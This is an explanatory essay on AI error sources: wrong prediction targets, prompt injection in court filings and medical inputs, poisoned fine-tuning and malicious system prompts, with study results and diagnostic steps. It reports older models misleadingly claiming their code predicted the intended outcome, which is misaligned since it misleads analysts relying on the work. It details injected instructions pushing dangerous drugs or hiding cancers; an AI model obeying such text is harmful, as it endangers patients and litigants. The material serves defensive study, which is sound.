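A predicted probability can be for the wrong outcome. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026), Zhang and Coston studied what happens when an analyst asks a language model to write a program that predicts risk in child welfare, health care or employment.

Child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody steps in. The records don't measure that likelihood, because some of the children were investigated and received help.

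Suppose that 60% of one group of children would be reported again without help. The agency investigates 80% of them, and its help halves the risk to 30%. The rate in the records is then

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.36$$

In a second group, the risk is 40% and the agency has investigated nobody, so the records show 40%. A program trained on all the records would rank the second group as more urgent. It could predict the recorded outcomes very accurately and still direct help away from the children who most needed it.

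One solution is to train the program only on children whom the agency did not investigate, which gives 60% and 40%. In symbols, with X for what the records contain about a child, T = 0 for no investigation, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome without an investigation, this relies on

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,\,T=0]$$

The equation holds only if children with the same records had the same risk whether or not the agency investigated them. If workers chose the 80% because callers sounded frightened, and nobody recorded that, the remaining 20% were safer and the 60% estimate for the whole group is too low. There must also be some children of each kind whom the agency did not investigate.

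Zhang and Coston sent 9,240 requests to 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with seven levels of guidance. One of the 11, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, graded all the resulting programs by reading the code, and one of the researchers checked samples of its grades. The table shows how often the programs aimed at the right target. "Context" means a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions, without naming the target.

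| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Older models, context | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Newer models, context | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With context, the newer models got 448 of 450 programs right. When the prompt gave the target, the assumption and the method, both groups succeeded at least 99% of the time. The high score on the employment dataset without guidance may reflect familiarity, because researchers have used it to study this problem for decades.

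In 57% of child-welfare responses without guidance, the newer models' explanations mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code ignored this. Most of these responses at least warned that the program did not predict what the risk would be without an investigation.

Older models were less open about it. When given the context prompt or one of two fuller versions that also stated the target, they made a misleading claim in 8.1% of responses, nearly always that the program predicted the intended outcome when it did not. Without guidance, the rate was 3.8%. The extra information may have shown these models how to describe the right analysis before they could reliably write it.

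Better models may therefore need less help identifying the target, because they can often infer it from a description of the purpose. They would still need to be given the cost ratio for triage, because a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic can reasonably choose different ratios.

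## Instructions hidden in court filings and medical inputs

The people who wrote the triage prompt left something out, but outsiders can also add text to a prompt, which is called prompt injection. In August 2026, a Connecticut judge punished a litigant for trying this on a court. In controlled tests, researchers have used injected text to make medical models recommend dangerous drugs and overlook cancers.

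### How a document can give orders

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to summarise the other side's motion. The software extracts the file's text and combines it with the operator's standing instructions and the lawyer's request. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and any part of it can influence the answer. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's part priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and sometimes fails. Bush and Gray (2026) point out in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that nothing in the design reliably makes the model treat outside text only as data.

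Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs a customer's input as a command. Language models can't use this fix because they have no separate channel for data.

Hiding the text is easy because people and software read files differently. A PDF usually contains machine-readable characters as well as instructions for drawing the page. A person can't see white letters on a white page, but software that extracts the characters ignores their colour.

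It can also be unclear what counts as an instruction. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked the assistants Claude and Codex to write an answer sheet for an algebra quiz with five visible questions. The file also contained hidden text, including commands addressed to AI systems and an ordinary sixth question. Neither assistant visibly obeyed the commands, but both solved the sixth question, although Codex wrote that it was treating the embedded notes as content, not instructions. A quiz question is both content and a request for work, so a model that rejects every obvious command can still act on a hidden addition that fits the task. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the test doesn't give a failure rate.

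### The Connecticut filing

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a privacy and discrimination suit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in Connecticut Superior Court. The motion contained instructions, hidden in tiny white type, for any AI system reviewing it to agree with it and reverse a clerk's earlier ruling. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space on a paper copy and found the text. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text, but Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including jokes and a link to a video.

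Spader said that nobody at the court runs filings through AI and that the concealed text in the motion therefore changed no decision, according to the extracts in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. The case therefore shows an attempt at manipulation but not a wrong AI decision.

Elliott said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were jokes. Spader did not find this credible. In the decision of 6 August, he compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which the other side cannot see or answer. He withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically and required paper filings, but let the suit continue. In 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott objected that faint grey text could survive on paper and reach a computer when a clerk scanned the page. That is possible, although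 pure white text would not survive printing.

Connecticut had adopted a rule in June requiring people to verify an AI tool's output before they file it. Spader pointed out that such a rule does not cover someone who manipulates the input to another person's tool.

It is unclear whether the text would have worked on a court that did use AI. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When later asked about a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the text and ignored it. The ruling is better evidence than this explanation, because ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only after being asked about it. Even so, one test is weak evidence of how other tools would respond.

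Some courts use AI to read filings. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000, for hiding an instruction in a filing. The instruction told the court's AI to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that the court's system, Galileu, flagged the passage before the model processed it. Galileu also caught a hidden prompt in another case, in Bahia, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

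A legal research tool did follow planted text in a security test. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor disguised an attack as a witness quotation in a document. They then asked Vincent, an assistant from the legal publisher vLex, for the document's quotations. Vincent reproduced the planted text, which made a fake login page appear over the chat. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. As with Howard's sixth question, the planted text worked because it looked like what the user had asked for.

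All three court cases involve failed attempts, but they are poor evidence of how often injection fails, because courts can punish only what somebody notices. A successful injection might look like an ordinary summary that happened to favour one side.

### Tampered prompts and poisoned fine-tuning compared

To make a medical model give bad advice, an attacker can change its instructions or its training. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested both methods on the same patient records and tasks. They took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive care patients and used GPT-4 to shorten them. They used the first 1,000 for training and the other 200 for testing.

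Each model decided whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, prescribed drugs, and chose diagnostic tests. The attacker aimed to make the models discourage vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), and order unnecessary scans.

In the prompt attack, the researchers added a sentence to the normal instructions for each task. The attacker in this scenario is a company or individual who offers a medical chatbot and controls its hidden prompt. In the fine-tuning attack, they trained the model on harmful answers that the prompt attack had produced, then tested it with the normal instructions. Here the attacker is someone who distributes an altered model. Unlike a model with a backdoor, the fine-tuned model needed no trigger.

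The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation. PMC-Llama is an open model that its developers adapted for medicine.

| Model | Recommendation | Normal prompt | Tampered prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
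| Llama-3.3 70B | Vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Ultrasound | 40.0% | 98.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Vaccine | 36.0% | 11.9% | 88.6% | 2.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Dangerous drug pair | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 74.1% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | Ultrasound | 7.5% | 12.9% | 23.9% | 84.6% |

On GPT-4o, the two attacks had almost the same effect. The tampered prompt raised the rate of the dangerous drug pair by 60.2 percentage points, and poisoned fine-tuning raised it by 59.7 points compared with clean fine-tuning. Some of this similarity comes from the study's design, because the poisoned training answers came from the prompt attack.

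PMC-Llama mostly resisted the prompt attack, but only because it was bad at following instructions. Fine-tuning changed its behaviour as much as the other models'. A tampered prompt exploits a model's ability to follow instructions, which may explain why newer models were no safer. Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

The prompt attack's success depended more on the kind of patient record. On summaries of published case reports, the tampered prompt did little to change GPT-4's vaccine advice. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt suited patients who were still in hospital, while many of the published cases described completed treatment. A tampered prompt is also much easier to repair, because the operator only has to restore the original text, whereas a poisoned model must be retrained or replaced.

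The fine-tuning attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. Its success rose with the poisoned share of the training data, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. PoisonForge succeeded with 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, but its task was to insert a word or name into a poem. Yang and colleagues wanted the model to reach a wrong medical conclusion and justify it from the patient's record.

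The untampered models also differed widely in their vaccine advice. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient, and Llama-2 70B to only 8.0%. A hospital whose model advised most patients against vaccination could not conclude from this alone that somebody had tampered with it.

#### Benchmark scores and larger weights

Yang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o on either clean answers or only poisoned ones, then gave them three medical tests. The figures are the percentages of questions each version got right.

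| Fine-tuned task | MedQA, clean / poisoned | MedMCQA, clean / poisoned | PubMedQA, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9 / 78.9 | 73.6 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 62.3 |
| Prescribing | 80.8 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 71.7 | 67.7 / 61.2 |
| Choosing tests | 80.2 / 81.5 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 61.6 / 64.3 |

Two of the differences that the paper calls negligible are probably real. The 3.7-point fall on MedMCQA and the 6.5-point fall on PubMedQA are each more than three times their standard error. A hospital would still have been unlikely to notice either fall, because the poisoned model's scores look normal.

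The detection signal that the researchers propose is in the model's weights. For the open models, they used a form of LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to the original weights W:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad \lVert B\rVert_\infty = \max_{i,j}\,|b_{ij}|$$

The second expression, the largest absolute value in a matrix, tended to be higher when more of the training data was poisoned. The researchers compared versions of Llama-3.3 trained with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples and found a clearer difference in B than in A. They acknowledge that an auditor with a single model would not know what value is unusually large. They did not report this measure for small doses such as the 1% in PoisonForge, which an attacker would have more reason to use.

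They then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the weights. In the most successful case, the attack's success rate on X-ray recommendations fell from 100% to 72.0%, but the method helped less on the tasks that were easiest to attack. It is hard to see why it worked at all. The published formula replaces each weight x with x(1 − αe^(−x)), where α was at most 0.016. This reduces weights near zero by less than 2%, and it does not shrink large weights more than small ones, which is what the paper intends it to do.

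Rewording the input before it reached the model was more effective for GPT-4o. It cut the average success rate of the prompt attack by 33.4% and of the fine-tuning attack by 42.7%, while the cuts for Llama-3.3 were only 5.7% and 16.9%. An attacker could largely defeat this defense by including reworded inputs in the poisoned training data. The average reduction then fell to 10.5% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3.

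When GPT-4 was used as a separate check for harmful answers, its accuracy at telling clean answers from malicious ones was below 1%. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so GPT-4 probably accepted nearly all of the malicious answers as clean. Yang and colleagues recommend making all prompts visible to users and taking fine-tuned models only from trusted sources.

### Injected advice in medical conversations

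An attacker may be able to alter what a patient sends to a chatbot without controlling the chatbot itself. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*), using 12 medical scenarios and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They ran each scenario three times per model with an injection and three times without, for 216 conversations in total.

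Each conversation had six turns. The researchers altered the patient's message at the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, and judged the model's recommendation at the fourth. In some scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to make a poor treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes, seem reasonable. In the more dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines or studies to support treatments such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

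The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without one. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it every time there was an injection. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations but refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the 108 conversations, after the patient had asked about safety.

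In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack on larger models. Malicious code in the patient's web browser added hidden text to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four of five. No model recommended it in the control runs. With only five runs, even an attack that worked every time could have a true success rate of about 50%. But the controls show that the injection caused the advice, and a 50% rate would still be unacceptable for a drug like thalidomide.

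This attacker had an advantage that Elliott lacked, because the added text arrived as part of the patient's own message, whereas a model may learn to disregard commands in an attached document. The invented studies were also false evidence, not only instructions, so a model that ignored every command might still have treated them as real.

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared injections in the user's question with injections in retrieved documents. They tested 13 open models on their medical benchmark of 9,697 items, 1,226 of which contain an attack. They graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, counting an attack as successful at grade 2 or above and as seriously harmful at grade 3 or above. Successful attacks in documents were more likely than those in questions to cause only moderate harm. Defences that lowered the success rate did not always reduce serious harm, so a hospital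 that tracked only successful attacks could choose the wrong one.

The exact rates are less reliable because a language model graded the answers, and 27.2% of its verdicts on the attacks did not follow the required format. The researchers counted these as unsafe, which is cautious but may exaggerate the harm.

### Hidden text in scans, videos and discharge letters

Models that read images can also read words in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the written prompt, the image itself or the image before it. Some of the instructions in images were written in faint or tiny letters that a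 doctor would easily miss.

| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that these models made many ordinary errors. GPT-4o could miss a cancer because of such an error or because of the injection, and only a comparison with the untouched image shows how many more misses the injection caused. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models, possibly because they could not read it. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem. An instruction to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

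Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested somewhat newer models on 100 clips of surgical video. The tasks included spotting bleeding and finding a gauze sponge left in the body. False text on screen throughout the clip reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.80 to 0.50, that of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.74 to 0.22, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 0.65 to 0.24. The newer Gemini was more robust than its predecessor but still got half of the answers wrong.

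In a closer test of bleeding detection, a caption saying there was no bleeding made the models miss real bleeding, and a caption saying there was bleeding made them report it when there was none. Such captions are false statements more than instructions. Asking the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before deciding raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL under attack from 42% to 67%, but lowered that of o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. The intermediate assessments also contained errors, so a surgeon reading them might have found apparent support for the wrong conclusion.

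A missing diagnosis can be harder to notice than a wrong one. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to summarize them. One attack made the model write reassuring text that left out the patient's diseases. In one example, the summary omitted a kidney cancer. A second language model, which saw only the summaries, flagged 2 of 50 in one version of the attack and 1 of 50 in another. Two physicians given the same task on a sample of answers also flagged almost none of these summaries. A doctor who had read the original letter would probably notice a missing cancer, but summaries are meant to save doctors from reading the letters.

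The researchers also used a program that translates the model's internal activity into plain language. Using this text, the second model detected the same two attacks in 49 and 45 of 50 cases, respectively. The method did much worse on an attack that slipped a chosen blood pressure drug into the advice. In the most covert version of this attack, Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 answers, but the method detected the attack in only seven.

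None of these clinical experiments tested a model released in 2026. Howard's quiz and 404 Media's trial suggest that current assistants often ignore obvious commands in documents, but neither tested a medical decision or included enough runs to estimate a failure rate.

### System prompts that fail on one question

The attacks on medical advice affected every patient to whom they applied. Pham and Le (2025), in *CAIN*, looked for a narrower attack, in which a system prompt makes a model answer one chosen question wrongly but leaves its other answers mostly intact. They used a program to write such prompts, working only from the model's answers. The prompts are readable and do not resemble the targeted question.

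This looks like a backdoor triggered by the question, but the attacker does not train anything. Many people copy prompts from public collections and marketplaces, where an attacker could offer one that seems to work well.

Pham and Le targeted general-knowledge questions that each model had answered correctly. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the right answer. They also reworded the targeted questions to check that the attack did not depend on exact phrasing. The table compares a normal, hand-written prompt with the malicious one.

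| Model | Targeted questions, normal / malicious | Other questions, normal / malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 96.5 / 32.7 | 85.0 / 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100 / 28.2 | 52.1 / 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 / 52.4 | 68.2 / 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 99.6 / 69.5 | 69.2 / 61.0 |

The attack was most selective on GPT-4o-mini, whose answers to other questions did not get worse. On Llama-2 13B, the score on other questions fell by 18 points. A buyer could have noticed this drop by comparing the prompt with a simpler one. The results for commercial models are preliminary because they cover only ten targeted questions.

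The method has not yet worked on a complicated decision. Pham and Le tried to change GPT-4o-mini's verdict on one scientific paper without affecting its verdicts on others. With either a normal or a malicious prompt, the model judged only about 40% of the other papers correctly, so the attack had little accuracy to preserve. An attacker might have more success with a short factual question, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together.

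## How these failures differ from ordinary error

A single wrong answer seldom shows whether the error was induced or ordinary, but some differences appear over many answers. Induced errors tend to cluster on one wrong answer, occur on easy questions as well as hard ones, and recur when someone repeats the question. They also often leave average scores and the model's confidence almost unchanged. But the experiments include exceptions to all of these tendencies, and some ordinary errors have all of these features.

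### Direction of the error

Most attackers want one particular wrong answer, so the errors they cause should cluster around it. In the attack on prescribing, they did: a tampered prompt made GPT-4o recommend the same dangerous drug pair for most patients. The clustering was much weaker in the capital game, where most of Gemma-2-9B's extra wrong answers were cities other than the planted capital.

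A misaligned prompt can push errors in one direction even though nobody chose a wrong answer in advance. The words "at all" in the question about humanities grants favoured a yes. The prompt for veterans' contracts probably flagged too many contracts because its writers had corrected only the cancellations it missed.

Ordinary errors also follow patterns, so a repeated mistake is not by itself evidence of an attacker. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, usually because it looked attractive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation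 arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Easy and hard questions

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that ordinary errors will concentrate on rare facts and on problems that a model represents badly. A wrong answer to an easy question, such as naming Berlin as the capital of France, should therefore be more suspicious, because the model probably did not lack information about France.

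In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how difficulty affects induced errors in four decision models: TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and Microsoft Decision-1. Decision models choose an action immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and return a probability for each possible action. They can operate a web browser in well under a second per step.

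The researchers wrote 1,440 tasks, with six kinds of arithmetic at eight levels of difficulty. Each task was a simulated web page with some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. Every page came in three versions that differed only in the comment. One comment was harmless, one stated a false result as if somebody had verified it, and one gave a false interpretation of the numbers or symbols. On a page asking whether 2 is greater than 3, for example, the false result was that it is, and the false interpretation was that both numbers were negative. The true numbers stayed on the page in every version. Li and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the comments made false claims and gave no commands, so they resemble the passages planted in the building library.

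Comments stating a false conclusion worked best on the hardest tasks, while those giving a false interpretation worked best on the easiest. Jev 1.13 was typical. Among tasks it had solved with the harmless comment, a false conclusion produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence in 25.6% of the easiest tasks and 64.9% of the hardest. With a false interpretation, the rate fell from 65.6% of the easiest tasks to 11.5% of the hardest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model accepts a ready-made answer when it cannot do the sum in one step, and calculates accurately from the false premise when it can.

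If somebody altered the weight in a patient's record, a hospital system that calculates doses from body weight could do the arithmetic correctly and still give the wrong dose. An error on an easy question is therefore a reason to check the inputs, though tampering can also cause errors on hard questions.

### Repetition and voting

When a model guesses, its answers often vary, as with the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. A planted error has a stable cause, so it should recur more often, though not necessarily every time. The text attack on the building library succeeded at least once on 57 questions, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 19 of them.

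This difference determines whether voting helps. Suppose a system answers a question five times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least three answers are:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

Taking the majority of five independent answers cuts a 10% error rate to about 0.9%. But if all five answers rely on the same planted document and repeat its false claim, the majority is wrong every time. Voting can even raise the error rate. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of repeating the planted claim, the majority repeats it about 68% of the time.

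The 0.9% figure also assumes that ordinary errors are independent, and often they are not. A model could be wrong 10% of the time because it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, in which case voting would leave the error rate at 10%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this with up to 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The error in one answer to question j has two parts:

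$$e_j = c_j + \varepsilon$$

Here c_j is the part of the error that recurs whenever the model answers that question, and ε is random. The random parts were almost uncorrelated between answers, so averaging shrinks them but leaves c_j unchanged. Averaging across different models barely reduced this bias on three of the four sets of questions, because the models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. The bias would have shrunk almost fourfold if their errors had been independent. It arose without any tampering. Mistakes in the answer key could have produced the same pattern, but removing the suspect questions changed the result only slightly.

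In the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a vote cannot identify which one. Voting works well against random errors, but when it fails, the failure doesn't show whether the error was planted or is a popular misconception.

### Average scores

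Ordinary errors usually lower a test score because they are spread over many questions. A targeted error can leave the score almost unchanged, as PoisonForge and the medical models showed. Attacks on the prompt are even harder to detect from a test score, because a test on clean inputs does not contain the attack. Li and colleagues' four models averaged 91.0% on pages with the harmless comment, yet at least one of the two false comments produced the attacker's answer on 81.2% of tasks. A longer clean test would have measured the 91.0% more precisely without revealing the weakness.

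A misaligned prompt can go undetected in testing for a different reason. The people who write the prompt often choose the test cases too. If nobody thought to mention kidney function in the prompt, probably nobody included a patient with failing kidneys in the test, so the system would pass.

There are exceptions in both directions. Training on false information clearly lowered Gemma's accuracy in the capital game, and a malicious system prompt lowered Llama-2 13B's score even on untargeted questions. A model that had never learned the right doses for one rare disease, however, could do very well on a medical licensing exam. A stable average score is therefore weak evidence against either kind of error when it affects few cases.

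### Confidence

The decision models in *Too Fast to Doubt?* were well calibrated on clean pages, with an average expected calibration error of 2.6%. TypeSafe had trained Jev to give probabilities that match outcomes. The table shows each model's accuracy and its mean confidence, which is the average probability it gave to the actions it chose.

| Model | Harmless comment, accuracy / confidence | False conclusion, accuracy / confidence | False interpretation, accuracy / confidence |
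|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

False conclusions cut the accuracy of Microsoft Decision-1 by about 51 percentage points and its confidence by only one. Luna Decisions' confidence rose slightly while its accuracy fell by more than half. Across the four models, average calibration error rose to 36.7% with false conclusions and 36.1% with false interpretations.

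Confidence gave some warning in two of the eight combinations. Jev 1.14 resisted most false conclusions and stayed fairly well calibrated. Luna Decisions' confidence fell by about 22 points when it read false interpretations, and only 16% of the errors these caused had a confidence of 80% or more. In the other six combinations, most of the wrong answers the comments caused had confidence at or above that level.

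Accepting only very confident decisions from Jev 1.13 reduced the error rate on clean pages but increased it on pages with false conclusions. On clean pages, 0.7% of decisions with at least 80% confidence were wrong, compared with 0.2% of those with at least 95% confidence. On pages with false conclusions, raising the threshold from 80% to 95% increased the error rate from 75.3% to 95.9%, because it removed a third of the errors but more than 90% of the correct answers.

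The false comments lowered the probability of the correct action in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had solved on the clean page, including tasks where the model still chose that action. The researchers could detect this drop only by comparing each page with a clean copy, which a user normally doesn't have.

Li and colleagues also tested remedies. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information cut the attacks' success rate from 61.6% to 10.1%, but an assistant that has to summarise a discussion can't ignore the comments in it. Telling the models to weigh the comment against the original numbers made false conclusions succeed less often in all four models, but false interpretations succeeded more often in three. The instruction may have led the models to include the false premise in their calculation.

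Switching to a chat model and letting it reason briefly helped much more. On 48 of the tasks, with the instruction to weigh the comment, Luna Decisions got 38.5% of the poisoned pages right. GPT-6 Luna, a chat model with the same base, got 68.8% with reasoning turned off and 95.8% with an average of 28 tokens of reasoning. About half of the gain came from switching models, and the rest came from reasoning. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

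These tests used simple sums on artificial pages and models that favor speed over deliberation, so the percentages do not apply to hospitals. But slower models have the problem too. In the building library, only 11.9% of the top-rated answers to attacked questions were right.

Models can also be overconfident without any attack. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate with all three methods it tested, though the scores could still help rank answers by reliability. With the poisoned building library, confidence scores ranked answers no better than chance, which suggests that a failure to rank answers is a better warning sign than overconfidence alone. That sign is imperfect, because the psychiatric triage chatbots, which nobody had tampered with, gave nearly all their answers the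 same high rating.

### Biased records, stale records and intent

Data that no one has tampered with can cause errors that have every feature of planted ones. In Zhang and Coston's child-welfare example, every entry in the records could be accurate, yet a program trained on them would repeatedly rank the wrong families as urgent.

A strike on a school in Iran is a disputed example of harm from an outdated record. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) gives 123 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting platform, and struck more than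 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to O'Connor, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes how the record went out of date, drawing mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images showed a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances that had since divided the school from the military area. At least some analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

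Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

None of these accounts suggests that anyone falsified the record, so this was not data poisoning. Whether the software made an error depends on its task. If the task was to find sites that the database listed as military, it may have done so correctly. If officers relied on it to check that the records were current, but its instructions did not require that, the failure would be closer to a misaligned prompt. The public accounts do not show which was the case. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions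 that go unchallenged". He warned that AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies what the military already does.

A poisoned record differs from a stale one in intent, which a system's output doesn't reveal. The immediate repair for either is to correct the record and anything derived from it. To find further damage, an investigator who discovers a poisoned record should check everything else from the same source, whereas a stale record is a reason to check others of the same age.

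### Diagnosing one wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu could attribute errors to false training because they had matched controls. An organisation with a single wrong decision has no such controls, but it can change one thing at a time and see whether the error goes away. It should first save the exact prompt, the documents and the model's version and settings, because a supplier may withdraw or update the model. The steps below use the earlier example of a blood thinner at double the safe dose.

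1. **Repeat the request.** Run the same prompt with the same documents about 20 times, in separate conversations. If the dose varies, the model was probably guessing. If the double dose keeps returning, the cause is something stable, such as a document, the prompt or a misconception. Twenty safe answers in a row would not clear the system, because a model that gave the wrong dose 14% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 20 tries.

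2. **Reword the prompt.** Change the wording but keep the meaning, then add any requirement that was missing. If a sentence about kidney function corrects the dose, the prompt was probably incomplete. This is not proof, because new wording can also remove a trigger, make the retriever fetch other passages or steer the model away from a planted falsehood. One poisoned model named Chile's currency correctly until the question asked for the capital first.

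3. **Remove the attached documents.** Take them all out, then restore them one at a time. If the double dose returns with one particular document, that document very likely contributed to it. Its author may have lied, made a mistake or written it before the guidance changed. If the error persists without any documents, they may still be the source, because a claim can survive in summaries that the system made from them, as it did in the building library's graph.

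4. **Change the model.** Keep the prompt and the documents the same. If a different model gives the same dose, suspect the input, and if only the original model gives it, suspect that model's training or ability. Agreement is weak evidence, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages. A model that avoids the error may simply be worse at following a bad prompt, as PMC-Llama was.

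5. **Ask for the probability separately from the action.** As in the two-query method for triage, ask in a new conversation how likely the dose is to cause serious bleeding, without requesting a decision. If the model states a high risk but had recommended the dose anyway, the problem may lie in its priorities. If it states a low risk, false or missing information is more likely.

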